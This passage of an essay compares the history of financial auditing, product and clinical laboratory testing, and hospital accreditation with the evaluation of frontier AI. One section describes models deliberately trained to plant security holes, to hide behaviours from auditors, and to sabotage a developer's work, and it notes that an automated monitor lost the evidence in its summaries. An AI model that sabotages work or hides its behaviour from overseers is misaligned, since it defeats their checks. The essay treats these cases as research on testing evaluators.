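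The test was whether the auditor had used the skill and care of a reasonably competent auditor. This rule is workable for a young profession because it doesn't require a written standard. But it measures each auditor against the others. If no auditor counts stock, an auditor who doesn't count it is being reasonable, so nobody has a legal reason to start counting.

In the 1920s Royal Mail, a British shipping group, topped up its reported profits from secret reserves, money it had set aside in better years without disclosing it. Readers of the accounts mistook this money for current shipping profits. The chairman, Lord Kylsant, went to prison in 1931 over a misleading prospectus. The auditor stood trial beside him over the accounts, but the jury acquitted both men on that charge after leading accountants testified that secret reserves were common. As in Kingston Cotton Mill, the auditor argued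 that he had done what other auditors did. In 1947 Parliament made clear that accounts concealing such transfers did not give a "true and fair view", the phrase that British auditors still use.

McKesson and Robbins was an American drug company whose president was a convicted swindler living under a false name. In 1938, about $19 million of the company's $87 million in assets turned out not to exist, mostly stock in imaginary warehouses and debts owed by imaginary customers. The company's auditors, Price Waterhouse, had examined the paperwork and found it in order, but the president and his brothers had forged it. In 1939 the accountants' institute told its members that, where practicable, they should watch companies count their stock and confirm debts directly with customers. The SEC also began to take more interest in how auditors worked.

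Agreed accounting standards would have helped at Royal Mail, but not with the invented assets at McKesson or the exaggerated stock at Kingston, where the auditor needed to inspect the goods. For most of this period, then, the lack of agreed methods for checking that assets existed probably did more damage than the lack of agreed criteria for measuring profit.

Enron is the reverse case, in which auditing failed even though American accounting standards were long and detailed by 2001. The energy company used complicated valuations and off-balance-sheet entities to overstate its profits and hide its losses. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had told the board's audit committee in 1999 that some of Enron's practices "push limits". Andersen did not press for a change, and no director objected or asked for a second opinion. Andersen also sold Enron consulting services and did much of its internal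 auditing, so it was partly checking its own work and would lose a large income if Enron dropped it.

This conflict predated accounting standards. Edwards and West identified 69 British companies that bought a "continuous audit" in the second half of the nineteenth century. Accountants checked the books throughout the year, supposedly for the shareholders, but this largely helped directors monitor their staff. Fees were often £200 to £300 and could reach £800, at a time when the average wage was under £50 a year.

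Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 in response to Enron and to WorldCom, a telecommunications company that had overstated its income by about $9 billion. The Act ended the profession's self-regulation and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), 106 years after New York's first licences for accountants. Firms that audit listed companies must register with the board, which sets standards for their auditing and independence, inspects their work, and can fine a firm up to $2 million. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI.

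### Whether investors learned anything from early audits

*Agency Problems, Auditing, and the Theory of the Firm* (Watts and Zimmerman, 1983) makes the best-known argument that auditing works without regulation. A company's owners are often not the people who run it, so they want to know that the managers are reporting honestly. Honest managers want to prove that they are, since investors who suspect cheating will pay less for the shares. Both sides therefore gain from hiring an auditor, and an auditor known to favour managers would soon lose business because investors wouldn't trust its audits. The paper's evidence includes audits in English merchant guilds from the fourteenth century and later in joint-stock companies, many of which adopted audits before the law required them.

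Maltby and Chandler collect several objections to the theory. The auditor is also a hired agent with interests of his own, so by the theory's own logic, somebody must watch the auditor, and somebody else must watch that person. The theory also assumes that a medieval guild member and a Victorian railway shareholder wanted the same thing from an audit. And companies had other motives for audits, which could be a way to avoid telling the public more. Victorian witnesses tended to prefer compulsory audits to compulsory publication of accounts, because competitors could read published accounts.

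These objections don't refute Watts and Zimmerman, but they limit what voluntary audits can prove. The fact that companies bought them shows only that companies thought audits were worth the fee, not that the audits were accurate or even that investors paid attention to them.

Bourveau and colleagues have better data, from the annual reports of 1,528 American public companies up to 1940, which they searched with software for auditors' statements. Fewer than 30% of companies had an audit in 1900, and about 80% had one in 1933, before the SEC existed. Companies tended to choose auditors who were nearby, knew their industry, and had many clients without depending heavily on a few of them. This is modest evidence that many companies were buying a real examination, because a company that only wanted its accounts approved would have done better with a struggling auditor who needed its business.

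There is also direct evidence that outsiders relied on audits, from a case in which an audit failed. In the 1920s a finance company called Ultramares lent money to a rubber importer after seeing a balance sheet certified by the auditors Touche, Niven. The importer was insolvent and had invented many of the debts it claimed customers owed. Ultramares lost money and sued the auditors. The court refused to make auditors liable to every lender for ordinary negligence, but it allowed lenders to bring claims for fraud or gross negligence.

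In *Investor protection under unregulated financial reporting*, Barton and Waymire (2004) examined whether good accounts protected investors in the stock market crash of October 1929, when federal law did not yet require audited accounts from companies in general. They studied 540 common stocks on the New York Stock Exchange and found that companies reported better where managers had stronger incentives to supply the information investors wanted. They also found that companies with better reporting before the crash had smaller falls in share price during it.

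One plausible explanation is that investors who could see what a company owned had less reason to panic. But well-run companies may have both published better accounts and been safer investments, just as careful owners may have been more likely to have their boilers inspected. Leftwich (2004), discussing Barton and Waymire's paper, accepted its finding about managers' incentives but called its finding about share prices questionable, given the limits of both the theory and the tests. Barton and Waymire studied the quality of reporting as a whole, of which an audit is only one part. Their results suggest that accounts carried useful information before there were standards, but don't show how much of it auditors contributed.

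If unregulated accounts had already given investors all they needed, regulation after 1934 should have added little. Bourveau and colleagues found that companies the SEC forced to hire an auditor showed no clear change in market value or in how easily their shares traded, compared with companies that already had one. But the requirement raised the share of audited companies by at most eight percentage points, so the study had few companies in which to detect an effect.

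Binz and Graham (2022), in *The Information Content of Corporate Earnings*, used a narrower measure and found that earnings announcements gave the market significantly more information after the 1934 Act. They calculated how much an investor could have made in the three days around an announcement by knowing the earnings just before everyone else, buying shares if earnings had risen and betting against them if earnings had fallen. Larger profits imply a more informative announcement. They also measured how far share prices moved for a given surprise in earnings, and found that this response grew more for companies that had previously kept their sales figures secret than for companies that had published them.

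Enforcement looks like a better explanation for the stronger response than agreed accounting rules. The response appeared at once, while companies began to disclose their sales only gradually, and it was greater in industries and states where the SEC enforced the law more actively. Binz and Graham count accepted accounting principles among the Act's requirements, but the SEC had left the profession to define them, and the first bulletins were still some years away. Early accounts probably did inform investors, and did so better once companies risked punishment for misleading them.

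### Did better rules have to wait for a scandal?

Most of the changes in the law came after investors had lost a great deal of money. The 1844 Act followed company frauds, compulsory bank audits followed the Glasgow collapse, and the PCAOB followed Enron. Gilman's *The Decade That Rewrote the Balance Sheet* notes that the Dow Jones index of American shares had lost nearly 90% of its value by 1932. The securities laws came in the next two years. Researchers still disagree about how common fraud was before those laws. In 1969 George Benston found no evidence that it had been more common before 1934 than after. Joel Seligman later criticised Benston's search and, after doing his own, concluded that fraud had been much more common before 1934.

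British committees recommended little change to auditing in quieter years. In 1918 one committee considered requiring auditors to have professional qualifications but made no recommendation, because it had "not traced any mischief" that needed a remedy. In 1925 another found the law on auditors' powers and duties generally satisfactory. The Royal Mail case, which concerned misleading profits, went to trial in 1931.

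Some improvement came from ordinary practice. American auditors' statements were already becoming more alike before the SEC was created, including at companies that its audit requirement didn't cover, and Bourveau and colleagues give most of the credit to the accountants' institute and the stock exchange. But the Ultramares case sped up the change, and the auditors were also protecting themselves. Their statements grew about 50% longer, and they shifted from vouching for a company's financial position to giving an opinion on whether its accounts followed accepted principles. An auditor can defend such an opinion more easily, but it gives the reader less assurance, since a company can follow the principles and still be in trouble. In the banking crisis of 2008, with accounting standards and overseers in place, auditors gave clean reports to banks that had serious weaknesses.

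Delay sometimes had causes other than ignorance. Boiler engineers needed hundreds of explosions to learn which faults mattered, but auditors already knew that a manager could invent stock, because the judges in Kingston Cotton Mill had described how one did it. Price Waterhouse, which missed the imaginary warehouses at McKesson and Robbins, was a firm of British origin. Counting stock required no new technique, but it cost money. An auditor who insisted on it had to charge more than rivals who didn't, for a check that an English court had said was not part of the job. The American institute made the check a normal part of every audit in 1939, 43 years after that ruling.

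## Testing laboratories: competence was shown before methods were agreed

A careless laboratory is easier to catch than a careless auditor. Shareholders often learned that an auditor had missed a fraud only when the company collapsed. But anyone who dissolves a weighed amount of glucose in water knows how much a laboratory should find, and can send the same solution to sixty laboratories and compare their results. American pathologists started doing this in the 1940s, before they had reference methods for most of what they measured in blood. Product testers had started work fifty years earlier without any such check, so it is harder to tell how good they were.

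### Merrill's laboratory tested makers' claims

Fire insurers in Chicago were nervous about the World's Fair of 1893, where miles of new electrical wiring ran close to walls of plaster and jute. They brought in William Merrill, a young electrical engineer from Boston, to inspect the wiring. According to *Engineering Progress* (2016), an authorised history of Underwriters Laboratories (UL), his inspections were part of the reason insurers covered the fair. Insurers and some equipment makers then backed a laboratory, which Merrill opened above a fire-patrol station with $350 of equipment, a figure given in UL's *129 Years*. The laboratory later became UL.

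Merrill signed his first test report on 24 March 1894. It concerned asbestos paper that was supposed to be fireproof and non-absorbent. He found that the paper was fireproof but wrote that asbestos "cannot be considered a non-absorptive or an insulating material". He didn't need a standard for insulating paper because he could test the claims made for the product. Installers already had wiring rules, but several rival codes were in use until engineers merged them into a national one in 1897.

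UL followed this pattern. Its 1911 manual told engineers to describe the device, list the claims made for it, explain the plan of investigation, and record both the tests and the device's history in service before drawing conclusions. Readers could then see the basis for each conclusion and dispute it. Merrill recalled sitting up at night going through an early report on sprinklers page by page, afraid that engineers in the East would attack it. Instead, some of the makers he had criticised came to see him and began improving their sprinklers.

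Testing only the claims made about a product can miss hazards that no claim covers. UL tested whether asbestos burned, but not whether it was safe to breathe. In its own history, UL acknowledges that it and other fire experts helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools, and that the material later proved deadly to people who inhaled it. UL adds that asbestos also saved many lives from fire, which is probably true, but the fire tests gave nobody a way to weigh that benefit against the harm. An evaluator who checks only an AI company's claims about its model could miss a hazard in the same way.

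### How repeated tests became standards

In 1895 Merrill's small team completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000. UL kept receiving similar products, and it made its engineers use uniform terms so that they could compare the records. For example, an engineer who overheats one electric iron learns what that iron can withstand, but after thirty he has a fair idea of what to expect from any iron and can write that down as a minimum requirement. Makers could then read the requirements, change a product that had failed and pay for another test. Councils of outside experts, many of them from insurance, reviewed UL's findings.

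UL published its first standard, for tin-clad fire doors, in 1903, nine years after Merrill's first report. According to the company profile *Underwriters Laboratories Inc*, UL began testing fire doors only that same year. The standard must therefore have drawn on other people's knowledge, perhaps that of insurers who had seen such doors in burned warehouses. UL's experience with lamps and switches can't have taught it much about doors, though it may have taught it how to write a standard.

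At the end of 1903, a fire at Chicago's Iroquois Theatre killed about 600 people. The theatre's extinguishers were useless. According to UL's *Lessons Learned From Chicago’s Tragic Iroquois Theatre Fire*, Merrill later described them as ten cents' worth of baking soda in a five-cent tube, sold for $3. A simple test would have shown that they didn't work, but makers did not have to have them tested. Partly in response, UL introduced labels for approved products in 1906. Its inspectors also began visiting factories, since a maker could send the laboratory a better product than it sold in shops.

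UL was evidently willing to reject products. In its early decades, only about half of those submitted passed, and makers had to pay either way. At least one maker challenged UL. The Online Books Page's *More about Underwriters' Laboratories* lists a 1916 government report on a dispute over whether a refillable fuse was more dangerous than the fuses UL approved. UL's history includes no comparison of fires caused by approved and rejected products. Insurers relied on UL's reports before it had written standards, and the reports were probably more reliable than makers' own claims, but how often they were right is unknown.

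### Sixty laboratories analyse the same solutions

Outsiders could check the results that hospital laboratories produced. In 1945 the pathologist William Sunderman and colleagues in Pennsylvania sent one another samples of blood serum and compared their measurements. The results were so poor that a committee of the state medical society asked for a wider survey of common measurements, according to the Wisconsin State Laboratory of Hygiene's *The Evolution of Clinical Proficiency Testing*. Volunteer laboratories in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware took part in 1946, and William Belk and Sunderman published the survey in 1947.

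The survey covered 59 laboratories and seven substances according to Eckfeldt in *Proficiency Testing Schemes and Traceability*, while *External quality control in laboratory medicine. Progresses and future* gives about 60 laboratories and nine substances. On average, about 35% of the results were satisfactory, about 50% were unsatisfactory and 15% were gross errors. Doctors had been relying on such results to treat patients, although many were too inaccurate to justify it.

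This kind of exercise is a proficiency test, in which many assessors receive the same sample and the organiser compares their answers with a known one. A modern version can score each answer by its percentage deviation:

D = 100 × (x − X) / X

A laboratory's deviation is the difference between its result and the assigned value, expressed as a percentage of the assigned value. If a solution contains 100 milligrams of glucose per decilitre and a laboratory reports 130, its deviation is 30%. *Proficiency of European GMO control laboratories to quantify MON89788 soybean* describes a test that calculated food laboratories' deviations this way and let them use their routine methods.

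The organiser has to decide how large an error to accept from a laboratory, but can do so without any agreement on which chemical reaction laboratories should use or how much glucose in the blood is healthy. Belk and Sunderman could therefore measure laboratories' competence, which they found mostly lacking, before the profession had settled its methods or medical thresholds.

The College of American Pathologists followed the same order. In November 1947 its standards committee proposed a national survey of up to about 200 laboratories and planned to distribute standards for calibration and equipment later. *Seventy-five years of service* reports that the survey had reached 650 participants by 1949 and that about 500 of them returned results. The College began supplying standard solutions in 1951. Eckfeldt describes the 1940s and 1950s as a time of "discovering how bad things are" and dates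 the development of reference methods to the 1950s and 1960s. A national committee for laboratory standards, which required consensus among manufacturers, professional bodies and government agencies, did not follow until April 1968.

### What compulsory testing changed

Two decades of voluntary testing did not make laboratories reliable. In 1965 a CBS broadcast exposed poor work by some laboratories that took samples by post. A senior public health official then told a Senate subcommittee that proficiency studies had found errors in more than 25% of tests. Brooke reports in *Quality Clinical Laboratory Services for the American People* that some critics thought the figure was too high or applied only to laboratories other than their own. He also notes that most states and cities licensed barbers, while laboratories had until recently escaped almost all government control.

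The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Act of 1967 required laboratories that worked across state lines to have a federal licence and take proficiency tests, but the Act was vague about what counted as an acceptable result. The National Bureau of Standards reviewed two years of test results and found no meaningful change in the overall accuracy of either licensed or volunteer laboratories. Two years may have been too short to show an effect, but the requirements did not improve accuracy quickly.

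Some laboratories also learned to pass proficiency tests by giving the test samples special treatment. *Review of Proficiency Testing Services for Clinical Laboratories in the United States* (Peterson, Hill and colleagues, 2008) describes reports of laboratories that gave test samples to their best analyst, measured them several times and submitted the average. Some compared answers with other laboratories before submitting their own. Patients' blood samples were not handled this way, so the scores overstated the quality of everyday work.

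The next law followed a scandal over cervical smears, which technicians examine under a microscope for a few abnormal cells among thousands of normal ones. In 1987 Walt Bogdanich reported in The Wall Street Journal that laboratories were missing cancers because they rushed technicians through too many slides, sometimes paying them by the slide. Congress responded with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, and the rules under them limited each technician to 100 slides in 24 hours. This limit governed the assessor's conduct and addressed a fault that a chemistry survey could not have revealed.

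Proficiency tests for smears took much longer to establish. A chemist can prepare a glucose solution in minutes, but test organisers have to find smears whose diagnosis is already known. Federal rules required at least three pathologists to agree on the diagnosis for each test slide, and a biopsy to confirm precancerous and cancerous ones. National testing of the people who read smears began only in 2005.

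Under the chemistry rules issued in 1992, a laboratory had to analyse a set of five samples three times a year for most substances and get four of the five results within fixed limits. It had to treat the samples exactly like patients' samples. The 1988 law extended regulation to about 160,000 laboratories, many of them in doctors' offices, though those that performed only simple tests did not have to take proficiency tests.

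*Proficiency Testing 1995-2000* (Ehrmeyer and Laessig, 1995) reports early results from laboratories in Wisconsin doctors' offices. In 1994, 15% of these laboratories failed the first cholesterol survey and 12% failed the second, but only about 3% failed both. Ehrmeyer and Laessig infer that most of those that failed the first survey had corrected their problems. But the same figures imply that about 9% of laboratories passed the first survey and then failed the second. A laboratory that failed the first survey had about a 20% chance of failing the second, compared with about 11% for one that passed. A single survey result was therefore only weak evidence of a laboratory's competence.

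Laboratory tests became far more accurate over fifty years, and Eckfeldt gives the College's experts much of the credit. Automated instruments and better reference materials arrived in the same decades, so proficiency testing can't explain all of the improvement. Fixed rules also became outdated. Peterson and colleagues found in 2007 that the official list of substances had not kept up since 1992 and left out more tests than it included. They suggested that genetic laboratories, whose tests were multiplying, should prove their skill in shared steps such as reading a DNA sequence, instead of taking a separate proficiency test for every gene.

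### When the sample misleads

A prepared sample may not behave like blood from a patient. Processing and drying alter it, which causes errors on some instruments that would not occur with fresh blood. Laboratory scientists call this a matrix effect. Eckfeldt reports that some laboratories adjusted their instruments until the test samples came out right, which made their patients' results less accurate.

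The College therefore mostly graded laboratories against others that used the same kind of instrument. This avoided failing a laboratory because of an oddity in the sample, but a whole group could be wrong together and still pass. In about 1993 the College tried grading glucose against a single target. A marketing executive at a large instrument maker thought this was unfair to the company's product and urged its American customers to leave the College's surveys. By about 1998 the College had gone back to grading by instrument group for most of the substances that the government regulated.

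It then tried issuing one grade for regulators and another, based on the reference method, for the laboratory's own education. Most of its committees dropped the second grade in 2002 because some regulators had begun to penalise laboratories for it. Laboratories could no longer learn about certain errors without risking punishment for them. AI evaluators would face the same problem if a client or regulator saw the result of every practice test.

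### Accreditation and the freedom to choose a method

Proficiency tests check a sample of a laboratory's results, while an accreditation body also examines its staff, equipment and records. Australia set up the first national scheme for accrediting testing laboratories, the National Association of Testing Authorities, in 1947. The first international guide to judging laboratories' competence, ISO Guide 25, appeared in 1978, and ISO/IEC 17025 replaced it in 1999. Accreditors so worked for 31 years without an international guide, but many of the laboratories they assessed followed published standard methods for testing things such as metals and concrete.

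The 2017 edition of ISO/IEC 17025 contains these requirements:

| Requirement | Clause | What the laboratory must do |
|---|---|---|
| Impartiality | 4.1 | Keep looking for risks to its impartiality, and show how it removes or minimises them |
| Competence | 6.2 | Define the competence each role needs and ensure that staff have it |
| Traceable measurement | 6.5 | Link its results to a suitable reference through a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations |
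| Uncertainty | 7.6 and 7.8.3 | Evaluate the uncertainty of results, and state it where it affects their validity or whether they meet a limit |
| Comparison | 7.7.2 | Compare its results with those of other laboratories, where such comparisons are available and appropriate |

The standard doesn't prescribe a method for any particular test. If the customer has not specified a method, clause 7.2.1.4 recommends a published one but allows the laboratory to use a method that it has developed or modified. Clause 7.2.2.1 requires the laboratory to validate non-standard methods, methods it has developed itself, and standard methods that it modifies or uses outside their intended scope. The validation must be as extensive as the application or field requires.

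Validation here means showing that a method is good enough for its intended use. A laboratory with a new glucose test could run it on solutions of known strength, vary the temperature to see whether the result changes, and compare its results with those of an established method. Under clause 7.2.2.4 it must keep a record of the procedure, the requirements, the results and its conclusion that the method is fit for use. Guidance for AI evaluators has begun to include similar checks. For example, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* recommends comparing automated scores with human judgements.

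Laboratory testing is a mature field with thousands of published methods, yet its main international standard still lets laboratories use their own. This is good evidence that assessors can be trusted without all agreeing on a method. The standard does require a reference, however. Where a result can't be traced to units such as the kilogram, clause 6.5.3 requires an appropriate alternative, such as a certified material or a clearly described method accepted as fit for the purpose. An AI evaluator could meet the clauses on impartiality, competence and records now, but would struggle with traceability for many questions, partly because no certified sample of a dangerous AI model exists.

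### A proficiency test for AI evaluators

Polish meat inspection offers a simple template for testing laboratories' competence. Inspectors look for larvae of *Trichinella*, a parasitic worm. *Results of Proficiency Testing for Trichinella in Poland, 2015–2019* reports that between 365 and 394 laboratories each received four samples, one clean and the others containing one, three and five larvae. The clean sample reveals false positives, and the sample with one larva shows whether a laboratory can work at the limit of detection.

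An organiser could test AI evaluators by training a model to misbehave in a particular way and sending versions of it to several teams. Suppose the planted behaviour is leaving a security hole in programs that handle passwords. One version never does this, and three others do it at different rates. Six teams receive all four versions under code names and use whatever methods they like. If a version leaves the hole with probability p on each relevant task, the chance that a team will see it at least once in 300 such tasks is 1 − (1 − p)^300.

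| Copy | How often it leaves the hole | Chance of at least one in 300 tasks | Teams out of six expected to see one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Never | 0% | 0 |
| B | 1 task in 10 | Almost 100% | 6 |
| C | 1 task in 100 | 95% | 5.7 |
| D | 1 task in 1,000 | 26% | 1.6 |

Suppose that all six teams report copy B, three report copy C and none reports copy D. Six competent teams would all miss D about one time in six, so that result is unremarkable. But bad luck alone would make three or more teams miss C only about once in 500 rounds, so the teams that missed it either ran too few password tasks or did not recognise the hole when they saw it. The organiser has learned which teams to doubt without prescribing a method or deciding whether one hole in a hundred programs is tolerable.

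Researchers already have some of the materials for testing auditors. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, which they are trained to hide partly by steering conversations away from it. Anthropic has also run a small blind test on one auditor, reported in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). The test used five models, three of which had been trained to sabotage the company's work. The auditor had two hours and the output of an automated testing system, and he classified all five correctly. The chance of doing so by random guessing is 1 in 32.

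On its own, the automated system clearly flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded incriminating conversations with the other two, but these were lost in summaries and averages covering about 2,100 conversations. The auditor found them by reading the highest-scoring conversations himself. A proficiency test should expose this kind of fault, because a client otherwise could not know that the summary had left out the evidence. The result is weaker evidence about outside evaluators, since the auditor was an Anthropic researcher who does this job before the company's releases, and the saboteurs had not learned to hide.

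The auditor rated both unsabotaged models as somewhat suspicious, and one of them gave a clearly false report while acting as a monitor. The organiser of a *Trichinella* test can be fairly sure that the clean meat contains no worms, but the organiser of an AI test knows only that nobody planted a fault in the clean copy. A team that reports a fault there may have found a real one.

Evaluation teams would also be tempted to put their best people on the test, as blood laboratories did before 1988. The remedy is to disguise the samples. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, describe how Houston's crime laboratory mixes made-up cases into its ordinary work in addition to the announced annual tests. An AI company could do the same by occasionally giving its evaluators an altered model without telling them. The matrix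 effect could also recur, because a behaviour that researchers plant in a few days of training may be easier to find than one that emerges by itself. A team's score would then overstate its skill on real models.

Proficiency tests can't cover some questions about AI, because the organiser doesn't know the answers. An organiser can make a model that hides a flaw in its code, but can't know in advance whether a model will help somebody build a weapon once millions of people are using it. A biopsy can settle a doubtful smear within days, but it may take years to find out that a prediction about misuse was wrong. In the meantime, the evaluator who made it could pass every proficiency test.

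## Hospitals: accreditation began with a one-page minimum standard

In 1913 nobody knew how many patients a good hospital ought to cure, whereas the organiser of a laboratory survey knows how much glucose is in the sample. Surgeons founded the American College of Surgeons that year to admit only competent members of their profession, and almost immediately ran into this problem. The College rejected 60% of applicants in its first three years because their case records were too poor to show whether they were competent, according to McGeary's *Medicare Conditions of Participation and Accreditation for Hospitals*. It had to improve the hospitals where surgeons worked before it could judge the surgeons.

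In *Surgeons, Hospitals, and Patients*, Bowman (1917) described what he had found as the College's director. The leading surgeon of a hospital with about 200 beds told him that the hospital had always got along very well without case histories. Trustees across the country allowed operations after "the merest guesswork in diagnosis". Doctors also sold patients to surgeons for a share of the fee, which Bowman considered the main cause of unnecessary operations.

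In its yearbook, the American College of Surgeons (1918) asked what standards hospitals had and what standard would be acceptable, and said medicine offered no precedent to guide it. The College could start finding out what hospitals did before it had decided what standard they should meet.

### Codman wanted to count results

Ernest Codman, a Boston surgeon, thought a hospital should follow every patient long enough to see whether the treatment had worked, and then learn from the failures. He called this the "end result idea". The American College of Surgeons' *Ernest A. Codman, MD, FACS, 1869-1940* recounts that he resigned from Massachusetts General Hospital because it promoted surgeons by seniority, which he thought incompatible with his idea, and opened his own small hospital. *A Study of the "End Result" System* (1918), a British review of a pamphlet that is evidently his, describes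 notes on 270 cases from four years. Codman recorded whether each treatment had succeeded and the probable reasons, with a frankness that startled the reviewer.

The College made Codman chairman of its committee on hospital standardisation in 1913, but it did not go on to judge hospitals by their results. One obstacle was that many hospitals had no records from which to count results. Codman had told surgeons in 1912 that they needed adequate records to study results, according to the American College of Surgeons' *The “Minimum Standard” Document*.

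Doctors also disagreed about what they were treating. In 1920 Codman organised a registry to collect X-rays and microscope slides of each case of bone sarcoma, a cancer. According to a timeline from the American College of Surgeons, the registry's committee soon found that many of the cases were not sarcomas, and that doctors had no standard terms for the ones that were. Doctors would therefore have had to agree on diagnoses before they could count results.

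Death rates are also hard to compare when hospitals treat different patients. Suppose a suburban hospital operates on 800 routine patients and 200 emergency patients, and loses 2% of the routine patients and 20% of the emergency patients. A city hospital operates on 200 routine patients and 800 emergency patients, and loses 1% and 15%. The city hospital is better at both kinds of surgery, but 122 of its 1,000 patients die, compared with 56 in the suburb. A rule against death rates above 10% would fail the better hospital. McGeary notes that regulators would have to adjust for how ill the patients were, and would still have to examine individual cases to find out what had gone wrong.

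The College also had no legal power over hospitals, and few would have volunteered for a scheme that exposed their failures as openly as Codman exposed his own. Bowman had promised hospitals that the College's studies would be "helpful always rather than critical".

### What the one page required

The College's regents formally adopted the Minimum Standard on 20 December 1919. It had five requirements, which McGeary summarises:

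| Requirement | What the hospital needed | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Organised staff | A defined medical staff, working under rules that the hospital's governing body had approved | Doctors might ignore the rules |
| Qualified members | Licensed medical graduates who were competent, ethical and of good character | A qualified surgeon might operate badly |
| Case review | Staff meetings at least monthly, and periodic reviews of each department's work based on patients' records | Colleagues might excuse each other's mistakes |
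| Written records | A complete record for each patient, including condition on discharge, follow-up and any autopsy findings | A well-documented treatment might be the wrong one |
| Diagnostic facilities | At least a clinical laboratory and an X-ray department | The laboratory's results might be inaccurate |

An inspector could check most of this in a short visit by reading the minutes of staff meetings, pulling some patients' records and asking to see the X-ray machine. "Competent" was a matter of judgement, but the standard did not require surgeons to agree on when to remove an appendix, so the College could start inspecting while doctors were still arguing about which treatments worked.

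Public Health Service advisers explained the reasoning behind this type of standard in a 1967 article that McGeary quotes. The standard measures a hospital's capacity for good care, on the assumption that good care will usually follow and is very difficult without that capacity. The assumption is sensible but easy to take too far. A hospital could meet the laboratory requirement with a laboratory as bad as many of those that Belk and Sunderman tested in 1946.

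The College had criteria for how a hospital was organised but not for how its patients fared. Hospital accreditation is therefore a good precedent for starting evaluation with a few crude criteria, but a weaker one for starting without any criteria.

### 89 hospitals out of 692

The College's inspectors visited 692 hospitals with 100 beds or more. Only 89 passed, and nobody told the patients of the 603 that failed. Cashman, Bierman and Myers, in *The "Why" of Conditions of Participation in the Medicare Program*, repeat a story that the findings were so shocking that the survey committee ordered the reports on individual hospitals destroyed. In the popular version, College officials burned the list in the basement of a New York hotel. The College published lists of approved hospitals only after hospitals had had time to meet the standard and had generally accepted publication.

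It is not clear what standard the 89 hospitals had met. Cashman and colleagues, who were federal health officials, date the survey to 1916, say that the College never published or kept its criteria, and call the later programme "watered-down". McGeary and Jacobs (2026), in *75 Years of Accreditation Reflect a Surgical Legacy*, say that the inspectors applied the Minimum Standard. McGeary dates their visits to 1919, and Jacobs to 1918 onwards. Even on these later dates, the inspections began before the College formally adopted the standard, so the inspectors probably used a draft or internal rules.

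In his 1928 presidential address to the American College of Surgeons, its founder Franklin Martin reported that 93.1% of hospitals with 100 beds or more met the standard, up from 12.9% in 1918. If the College relaxed its criteria after the first survey, some of that rise was not improvement. But McGeary also reports that the share of hospitals with an organised medical staff rose from 20% to 90% by 1935, and a change in the other criteria can't explain that increase.

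Approval was not automatic either. Only 18.1% of hospitals with 25 to 49 beds passed in 1928, slightly more than the 15.9% that passed in 1924. Many small hospitals probably couldn't afford a laboratory and an X-ray department. The inspectors kept failing them, perhaps because the hospitals were not paying for the inspections. Allen Kanavel, another president of the American College of Surgeons, said in 1931 that the College was spending over $75,000 a year on inspecting and assisting hospitals. He also said that better records had lowered the death rate, but he gave no figures and was speaking for the organisation that ran the scheme.

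### Medicare turned approval into money

By 1950 nearly 3,300 hospitals, more than half of those in the United States, met the standard, and the work had become too much for the surgeons alone. In 1951 they joined with the national associations of physicians, hospitals and doctors in general to form the Joint Commission on Accreditation of Hospitals. The Commission therefore inspected the same professions that governed it. It began charging hospitals for inspections in 1964.

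A year later Congress created Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. The law "deemed" any hospital accredited by the Commission to meet nearly all the federal conditions for payment. This is the first clear case of an outsider relying on the inspections with a lot of money at stake, and it came 46 years after the College adopted its one-page standard. Martin had claimed in 1928 that communities considered it a tragedy to have an unapproved hospital, but he was not a neutral source.

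Congress had practical reasons to rely on the Commission. The law passed on 30 July 1965, and the programme was due to start on 1 July 1966. The Commission already accredited 4,308 of the country's 7,123 hospitals, and federal policymakers didn't want to create a corps of national inspectors. Cashman and colleagues, who worked on the federal conditions, saw a problem with giving so much authority to a private body that the public could not hold to account. Except for reviews of whether patients needed the care they received, Congress had forbidden the health department to set standards higher than the Commission's, which the Commission itself described as the minimum for acceptable care.

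State inspectors checked the hospitals that the Commission had not accredited. Of about 2,400 such hospitals that Medicare admitted in 1966, only 15% had no significant deficiencies. Another 545 did not comply with the conditions, but the government admitted them because their patients had few other places to go.

The Commission had trouble refusing hospitals too. In 1969 and 1970 it gave provisional accreditation to Boston City Hospital, San Francisco General and other large urban hospitals despite widely publicised problems with their care. Congress responded in 1972 by authorising inspections to check accredited hospitals. In the first year, state inspectors visited 163 of them, and 107 lost their automatic right to Medicare payments.

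The state inspectors recorded 4,300 deficiencies in these hospitals where the Commission had recorded 2,993, and only 7% of the deficiencies were similar. The Commission blamed differences in team size and length of visit. The two groups also looked for different things. More than half of the states' findings concerned fire safety, while the Commission found more problems with medical staff, records and X-ray departments. In 1979 Congress's auditors judged the Commission's inspections more reliable than the states'. But a patient who knew only that a hospital had passed could not tell which problems the inspectors had looked for.

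### Do patients do better in accredited hospitals?

For most of this history, nobody could answer that question well. Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues note in *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures* (2011) that a lack of nationally standardised data had hampered earlier evaluations.

The best-known comparison is *Association between Patient Outcomes and Accreditation in US Hospitals*, which Lam and colleagues published in the BMJ in 2018. They compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies had reviewed instead, using records of 4.2 million patients aged 65 and over and separate surveys of patients' experience. The death and readmission rates below are adjusted for differences between patients:

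| Measure | Accredited | State-reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, 15 medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, six surgical conditions | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgical conditions | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

The differences in medical readmissions and patients' ratings were statistically significant but favored opposite groups of hospitals. The difference in medical deaths did not meet the significance threshold that Lam and colleagues had set in advance. If that difference is real, it amounts to four fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, which would be a large benefit from an inspection.

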